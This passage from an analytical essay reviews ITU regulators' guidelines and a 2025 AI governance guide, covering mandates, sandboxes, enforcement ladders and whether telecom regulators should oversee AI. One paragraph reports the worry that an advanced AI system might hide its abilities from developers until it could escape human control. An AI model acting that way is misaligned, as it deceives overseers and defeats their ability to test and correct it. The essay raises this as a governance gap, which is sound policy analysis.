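5. **Assign responsibility.** Create a lead AI regulator or give the work to existing bodies, define their powers, and train judges and officials.
6. **Start enforcing.** Require impact assessments for high-risk systems, write purchasing rules for ministries, pilot sandboxes, and let people obtain explanations, appeal and seek redress.
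7. **Monitor and revise.** Publish audit results and a register of government AI systems, and review the strategy and laws every two to three years.
8. **Look ahead.** Set up a unit to follow emerging models, join international alliances, and help develop testing standards and safety protocols.

Steps 2 and 5 cover much of what the GSR-24 guidelines leave out about authority. Stankovich names the telecommunications regulator as one of the existing bodies that could take on AI oversight. She also advises giving sandboxes a clear legal basis and protecting the public during trials.

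The roadmap is much less helpful on resources. It gives no costs or staff numbers, and no timetable apart from the review cycle. A government that followed it fully would need a coordinating body, an advisory forum, ethics boards for several sectors and a foresight unit. In a country of 800,000 people, the same few experts would probably serve on all of them. Mapping mandates would be a cheap way to start, since listing which agency can act on which complaint takes some lawyers' time but no new institution.

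ITU has since updated its own tool for step 3. CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* describes a January 2026 report that covers six factors, including data, infrastructure, skills and sandboxes. ITU consulted 88 experts from 38 countries, most of them from developing economies.

### What developing countries lack

Stankovich writes that all of the world's supercomputers were in 30 countries in 2023, and concludes that 85 per cent of countries lack the infrastructure to compete in AI. The measure is crude because countries can rent computing power abroad, but renting leaves them reliant on others, which worries her. Africa receives less than 1 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI, so few local firms can build an alternative.

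Data is also scarce. Rwanda and Bangladesh are exploring AI that predicts crop failures caused by weather, but they are short of labelled data, computing power and skilled people. Satellite images are often unavailable or too expensive for local developers. Automatic data collection misses people who are not online, so a system trained on this data may work worst for the poorest people.

One way around this is to use a foreign company's model over the internet. A local government, for example, could build a multilingual chatbot without training its own model. Stankovich presents this as making innovation more accessible, and it does, but it also deepens the dependence she describes elsewhere, because the supplier can change the price, the terms or the model itself. Models whose weights anyone can download reduce this problem if somebody in the country can run them.

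Weak enforcement may be the most important problem for a regulator. Many developing countries lack the legal frameworks and technical staff to monitor AI, so if they copied the EU's law, nobody would check compliance. In Brazil, civil society groups such as Coding Rights and Data Privacy Brasil have audited public-sector AI systems. A small regulator could use such audits as evidence, although private groups cannot force a company to open its records.

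In July 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reported that structural barriers still hindered fair access to AI.

In July 2025 ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, told the news agency AFP that "85 percent of countries don't yet have AI policies or strategies" (*Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation*, 2025). The 85 per cent in the guide is a separate figure about supercomputers.

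Her figure needs some caution, because it would leave only about 29 of ITU's 194 member states with a policy or strategy. The EU's AI Act alone covers 27 countries, and Stankovich also describes policies or strategies in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Nigeria. Bogdan-Martin was probably using a narrow definition or older data. Her broader point, that most governments had not yet decided what to do about AI, may well be right.

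### How quickly the guidance has dated

Parts of the 2024 article were soon out of date. Stankovich described the AI Act as "still being negotiated", although the European Parliament had approved it in March 2024. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, an issue paper, reports that the Act entered into force that August and describes the EU as still building the institutions to apply it in full. Stankovich also gave the maximum fine as 6 per cent of global turnover, the figure in the 2021 proposal, but the final law allows 7 per cent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, so countries that model their laws on the Act are copying rules the EU has been revising.

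US policy changed more sharply. The article presents President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as current, including its requirement that some developers share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AFP reported that in July 2025 he announced a plan with more than 90 proposals. The plan included a promise to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and its aim was to keep the United States ahead of China.

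The 2025 guide treats the AI Act as law and describes the US approach as driven by innovation and the market. In its weakest passage, Stankovich writes that most experts consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can, to be "decades, if not hundreds of years, away". She cites no survey or expert for this.

Some forecasters already expected much less time when the guide came out. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human AI researchers during 2027. Scenarios can be wrong, but test results also showed rapid progress. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete 50% of the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that this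 length was about an hour for the best model and had been doubling about every seven months. These are largely software tasks and do not cover everything a person can do, but governments still should not plan on having centuries, or even several decades.

This pace is also a problem for the roadmap's two-year review cycle. If the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold between reviews. Stankovich suggests a faster method, "living legislation", in which officials update technical rules when a model passes a set threshold, such as an amount of computing power. But a computing-power threshold could miss a capable model. Stankovich also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a competitive model with much less computing power than its rivals used.

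The guide's distinction between generative and agentic AI is also outdated. Stankovich links generative AI to concerns about misinformation and copyright, and she links agentic AI, which takes actions to reach a goal, to concerns about safety and control. She acknowledges that a product can combine the two, and leading models now routinely do. For example, an operator's agent that writes to customers and changes their contracts raises both sets of concerns.

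The guide covers risks from the most capable models only in fragments. Stankovich writes that advanced systems with poorly aligned goals could have catastrophic consequences and raise "existential risks". She also mentions the worry that a system might hide its abilities from its developers until it could escape human control, which ordinary testing does not address. Yet she then asks regulators to manage four groups of risk (ethical, economic, security and environmental), none of which includes loss of control. The roadmap mostly recommends watching for new developments and cooperating on safety protocols for these risks.

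Other parts of the UN system were paying more attention to AI's growing capabilities. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) opens with a chapter on AI agents, which begins with "Rapid Capability Improvements". In July 2026, ITU publicized a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with these capabilities. The warning came from an independent scientific panel of 40 members, co-chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

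The most practical ideas are in Stankovich's descriptions of other countries. South Korea requires developers of models above a certain computing threshold to assess risks and prepare for incidents. A US government centre tests models for dangers to national security, including help with cyberattacks and biological threats. Few developing countries could run such tests, but any of them could ask a supplier for its test results before a ministry buys a model, and add this request to the purchasing rules in step 6. They could also refer to a standard that ITU approved in December 2025, after the guide came out. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, the standard is a general framework for evaluating the performance, reliability and security of large AI models.

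## The 2025 and 2026 guidelines: overseeing AI and using it

The symposium's own guidelines remained much shorter than Stankovich's guide. GSR-25 took place in Riyadh from 31 August to 3 September 2025, with 1,200 participants from over 80 countries, a record. Haitham AlOhali, head of Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission, chaired it and presented the guidelines for adoption at an invitation-only roundtable on 1 September, so the agency heads again settled the text before the main sessions began.

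In the guidelines, published on the Digital Regulation Platform, the regulators describe themselves as "digital ecosystem builders". They mean that an authority should supervise the market and also bring ministries, companies and researchers together, open up shared data and infrastructure, and test rules before making them final. An authority that helps to build a market may find it harder to discipline the firms in it. One of the Riyadh panels recognised this risk and, according to ITU, wanted regulators to have financial and institutional autonomy so that working with companies would not compromise them.

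AI comes into this picture in two ways: regulators may have to oversee it, and they can use it themselves.

### Overseeing AI

In the passage that matters most for oversight, the regulators ask policymakers to update mandates as infrastructure, content and services merge, and add that this "may require oversight of digital platforms, data governance or AI". In Kampala they had only listed uncertainty about their roles as a challenge, but now they were telling governments that the law itself might have to change. Because they wrote "may", each country can still decide whether to give the job to the telecommunications regulator, another agency or nobody.

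For fast-moving fields such as AI, the regulators support co-regulation with expert institutions, civil society or industry. For example, an association of operators could write an accuracy test for customer service agents, while the regulator kept the power to penalize a failure. The guidelines require clear accountability from whoever takes on such a task, and public authorities remain responsible for protecting privacy. But in a country with two mobile operators, an industry code is an agreement between two companies, so the regulator would need to check that the code requires more than they already do.

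The regulators also recommend using recognised technical standards, including standards for AI, to structure sandboxes. This is an improvement because the 2018 and 2024 texts left open how a trial should end, and a standard can define what counts as passing. The "pre-agreed trigger" is also useful. A regulator might announce that if an operator's AI agent misquotes fees to more than 5 per cent of customers for two months running, a person must confirm every contract change. The operator knows the consequence beforehand, and the regulator does not have to argue for it from scratch when the figures come in.

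The regulators encourage "common baselines and principles" on AI ethics across borders, with explicit safeguards for national policy. A foreign supplier may ignore one small country's questions but answer ten countries that ask for the same test results. The safeguards make a common agreement easier to sign, but they also let any country opt out of the parts it dislikes.

Some of the 2025 sessions went further than the guidelines. The panel on consumer confidence called for algorithmic audits, which the guidelines did not include, along with redress mechanisms, explanations of AI decisions and visible sanctions for misuse of data. An algorithmic audit examines how an automated system behaves, for instance by submitting the same complaint in two languages and comparing the answers. A 2018 panel on algorithms had hoped for transparency but, according to ITU's record, did not propose a duty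 to audit.

Company representatives met separately on 1 September and, according to ITU, "supported exploring independent AI testing and voluntary certification for higher-risk AI". This would help a regulator that cannot test a model itself, but it commits companies to little. A supplier with a poor product could choose not to seek certification, so the scheme would work best if ministries and operators refused to buy higher-risk systems without it.

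The chair and two vice-chairs of the group that made the offer came from the SAMENA Telecommunications Council, MTN and AT&T (ITU, 2025). Operators mostly buy their AI models from others, so independent tests would protect them as customers. Amazon and TikTok contributed to that year's consultation on the guidelines, but ITU's list of documents does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the governments of the United States and China.

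Before the main programme, more than 100 people attended a masterclass on strategic foresight for AI frameworks, led by the ITU consultant Rafael Popper and Lamya Alomair of the Saudi communications ministry. Foresight here means working through several possible futures and deciding what to do in each, instead of relying on a single forecast. ITU had set questions about the purpose of guiding AI, signals, trends and scenarios, and the actions that would lead to the futures participants wanted. A regulator could use the method to decide what it would do if AI agents handled nearly all contact between operators and customers within two years, and which early signs to watch for. This suits AI better than a fixed plan does, but it only prepares a regulator to act, and the regulator still needs the legal power to do so.

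### Using AI

The regulators give more space to AI as a tool for their own work. They recommend building it into supervision, compliance and decision-making "where appropriate", and their examples include real-time spectrum monitoring, automated compliance alerts and smart licensing. In spectrum monitoring, sensors record the signals on each frequency, software compares them with the register of licences, and an inspector investigates any transmitter that appears to be unlicensed. AI can also speed up the analysis of consultations. An authority with 30 staff and 200 long submissions could use a model to group the submissions by argument, although somebody should still read the originals because a summary can easily omit an objection that only one respondent raised.

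Automated alerts need particular care because real breaches are usually rare. Suppose a system checks 10,000 measurements a day, of which 20 show a real breach. It catches 90 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. That makes 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the alerts are right. This is a very good list of places to inspect, but if every alert led to an automatic fine, about 85 per cent of the fines would be wrong.

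As safeguards for such cases, the guidelines say regulators should establish "clear accountability and appeals for automated decision-making", use tools that preserve privacy, tell the public how they use the technology, and avoid depending too heavily on proprietary systems. Appeals are to follow "the administrative law of each jurisdiction", so they will offer the least protection where that law is weak.

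The regulators ask for appeals only against their own automated decisions. They don't recommend appeals for customers whose lines an operator's AI has cut off. They present the safeguards as a way to "lead by example", so they may hope that companies will copy them, but an operator that didn't would not breach the guidelines.

A short session on RegTech (technology that helps with regulation and compliance) covered AI-assisted drafting and digital twins. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a network where an authority can test a rule before applying it to the real one. The panel wanted human oversight of these tools from the start. Three of its four members came from private firms, and the fourth was a regulator from the host country.

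Another panel recommended using "AI to regulate AI" so that oversight can keep pace with the technology. ITU's report does not describe how this would work. For example, a program could put 5,000 questions about fees to an operator's AI agent in both of the country's languages, and a second model could compare each answer with the published tariffs. A small authority could not do this by hand. However, the second model may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if one supplier built both. Staff would therefore have to check a random sample of the second model's grades, including some answers it marked as correct.

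The official summaries of GSR-25 present AI mostly as a tool for regulators rather than as something to oversee. *GSR-25 guidelines* (Zavazava and AlQurashi, 2025) places AI governance "front-and-centre" in regulation today, but its discussion of the guidelines' four pillars mentions AI only as a means of monitoring markets and making faster decisions. The takeaways in ITU's *Riyadh Outcome Statement* (2025) mention AI once, as a capability for "data-driven oversight". The 2026 guidelines took the same approach.

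### Ankara, 2026: seven essentials

GSR-26 met in Ankara from 12 to 15 May 2026, with over 1,000 participants. In its invitation that February, ITU had given the coming guidelines the working title "Minimum Viable Governance for Digital". The final text, the Digital Regulation Platform's *GSR-26 Best Practice Guidelines* (2026), consists of seven "essentials" that regulators should establish first, followed by a checklist for each:

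1. Choose a few public-interest outcomes, such as affordability, resilience and consumer protection.
2. Vary companies' obligations according to their function, market position and risk.
3. Collect credible evidence of whether the market delivers the outcomes.
4. Use incentives, such as temporary fee reductions, before more directive measures.
5. Supervise in steps, from guidance to stronger intervention, and scale back when performance improves.
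6. Test rules, review them and adjust them.
7. Coordinate with other authorities at home and abroad.

AI appears by name once, in the checklist for the sixth essential. Regulators should use it "to supplement human decision-making and oversight" in tasks such as gathering evidence, monitoring markets and detecting risks. Limiting AI to a supplementary role is sensible, but the regulators do not mention that they might also have to supervise it.

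The 2026 guidelines explain that this edition "does not revisit established principles that remain valid", so the 2025 request about mandates presumably still stands. They also prefer technology-neutral goals. Both are fair reasons to keep the text short, but a minister who reads only the "core kit" will not learn that AI oversight is an open question.

The speeches and sessions gave AI more attention. Zavazava put AI governance first among the emerging challenges in his roundtable speech (ITU, *Opening Remarks, Heads of Regulators Round Table, GSR-26*, 2026). At the opening ceremony later that day, he called for countries to share information on deepfake-driven fraud and algorithmic bias (ITU, *Opening Remarks, Opening Ceremony, GSR-26*, 2026). None of the eight main sessions in the final programme has AI in its title, but five include questions about it (ITU, 2026). Those questions cover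 coherent approaches to AI governance, consumers' ability to make decisions in an AI environment, the effect of sandboxes on AI innovation, AI for disaster response, and incentives for investment in AI. The agency heads had adopted the guidelines before these sessions, as the Polish regulator UKE (2026) reported from the roundtable.

Zavazava also announced that ITU would turn the guidelines into a self-assessment tool for regulators. This could give the guidelines more practical weight than earlier editions had. If the tool follows the checklist closely, though, it will cover whether a regulator uses AI but not whether the regulator can oversee it.

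### Applying the essentials to an AI service

Three of the essentials would work well for AI, even though the regulators did not write them with AI in mind. The Kampala example shows how they would apply to an operator's AI agent that misquotes fees and gives worse service to speakers of the second language.

Under the second essential, a regulator maps the companies behind a service and assigns duties "by the actor's role, not by the legacy regulatory category alone". The operator would be responsible for what its agent tells customers. The supplier of the model would provide test results and give notice before changing the model. This partly answers the question of liability that the 2024 guidelines left open. However, the regulator may be unable to enforce these duties on a foreign supplier without a local licence, so the operator would have to write them into its contract with the supplier.

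Under the checklist, regulators should also concentrate stronger obligations where there is evidence of market failure and incentives have not worked. This condition fits AI less well. A wrong disconnection can leave someone unable to call an ambulance, so it would be a mistake to try incentives first and wait for evidence that they had failed.

The third essential, evidence, may be the most useful. For each indicator, the regulator specifies who reports it, from what data, by what method and how often. It then verifies the important indicators. Here these could be the rate of wrong answers in each language and the share of customers who reach a human when they ask for one.

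Verification need not take much staff time. Suppose the operator reports the same error rates as before, 4 and 11 per cent, and the regulator checks a random sample of conversations. With 100 conversations in each language, the margin of error on the seven-point gap is also about seven points, so the gap might be due to chance. With 400 in each, the margin falls below four points and the gap is clearly real. At five minutes per conversation, one person could check all 800 in less than two working weeks.

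The regulators call this capability "observability". In the consultation, Global Voice Group (2026) had urged them to adopt a much stronger form, with continuous access to "raw, untampered data" from telecommunications, finance and digital services. The company sells monitoring systems to governments, so it had an interest in the outcome. The regulators instead chose a limited set of indicators, regular reports and targeted checks. This is the better choice for AI services, because raw data from a customer service agent would include millions of private conversations.

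The fifth essential covers the regulator's response. A regulator could publish a ladder of escalating steps, starting with a correction plan if the error rate exceeds 5 per cent in either language. If the rate was still too high after three months, a person would have to confirm contract changes. If it was still too high after six months, the regulator would suspend the agent. The regulator would lift the restrictions after the rate had stayed below 3 per cent for six months. The guidelines also require notice and a chance to respond, which makes an order more likely to survive in court.

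Steps like these rely on the service staying roughly the same from one stage to the next. But a supplier can replace the model overnight, and six months of good results with the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The regulator should therefore repeat the checks after any major update and keep an emergency power to respond to sudden, serious harm.

The sixth essential also fills some of the gaps in the earlier advice on sandboxes. Regulators should now give each trial clear objectives, application criteria, indicators, and conditions for expanding, adjusting or closing it, which covers most of what a small authority needs to draft a sandbox.

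### Should telecommunications regulators oversee AI?

The argument for having telecommunications regulators oversee AI is mainly practical. They already have staff, budgets, complaints desks and engineers who understand networks and data. They can demand records from operators and order them to correct bills. A new AI agency would start with none of this and might wait years for legislation. Stankovich lists this role as an option for ICT regulators, and Best expected them to take it on.

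However, the regulator's powers usually cover only the companies it licenses. They do not extend to AI in other industries, and they barely apply to a foreign chatbot that people use over the internet. A regulator might be able to order operators to block the chatbot, but blocking the whole service is a crude way to deal with a misleading answer.

Overlapping responsibilities are another problem. Besides the data protection and consumer agencies in the Kampala example, the competition authority may have jurisdiction over an AI agent if its supplier makes switching difficult. The agencies may contradict each other, or each may wait for another to act. One Riyadh panel advised regulators to concentrate enforcement on competition, consumer protection, data governance and privacy, because rules in those areas can last while technologies change. In many countries, other agencies are responsible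 for much of that work. The seventh essential, a clear written division of responsibilities, is a partial remedy.

Telecom regulators' limited expertise in AI is a weaker objection to having them oversee it than it seems, because the alternative is another body the country already has. Someone who can design a spectrum auction does not necessarily know how to test a language model, but the staff of a consumer agency or ministry usually do not know either, and a telecom regulator's engineers may learn faster.

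The case for having the telecommunications regulator oversee AI depends largely on how wide the role is. The case is strong for AI in operators' own services, where the regulator can often start with its existing powers over prices, complaints and service quality. It is much weaker for AI in the whole economy. The regulator would then need a new law, more money and people who know about medicine and credit as well as networks, which would more or less amount to creating a new agency inside the old one.

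National practice differs. Brazil's Anatel has kept largely to its own sector, and the British approach also keeps Ofcom within its field. India's regulator, TRAI, looked beyond its sector. Its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (July 2023) proposed an independent statutory authority for AI in all sectors, rather than simply a wider remit for TRAI, and legally binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people.

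None of this counts as a success for the recent guidelines. TRAI's recommendations and Anatel's first AI consultation both came before the Kampala meeting, and ITU's report on GSR-25 contains no example of a national AI rule based on the guidelines. Similar wording would not show that the guidelines influenced a regulator, because Anatel, TRAI and Ofcom all made submissions to the 2025 consultation and may have been the source of any ideas their work shares with the guidelines.
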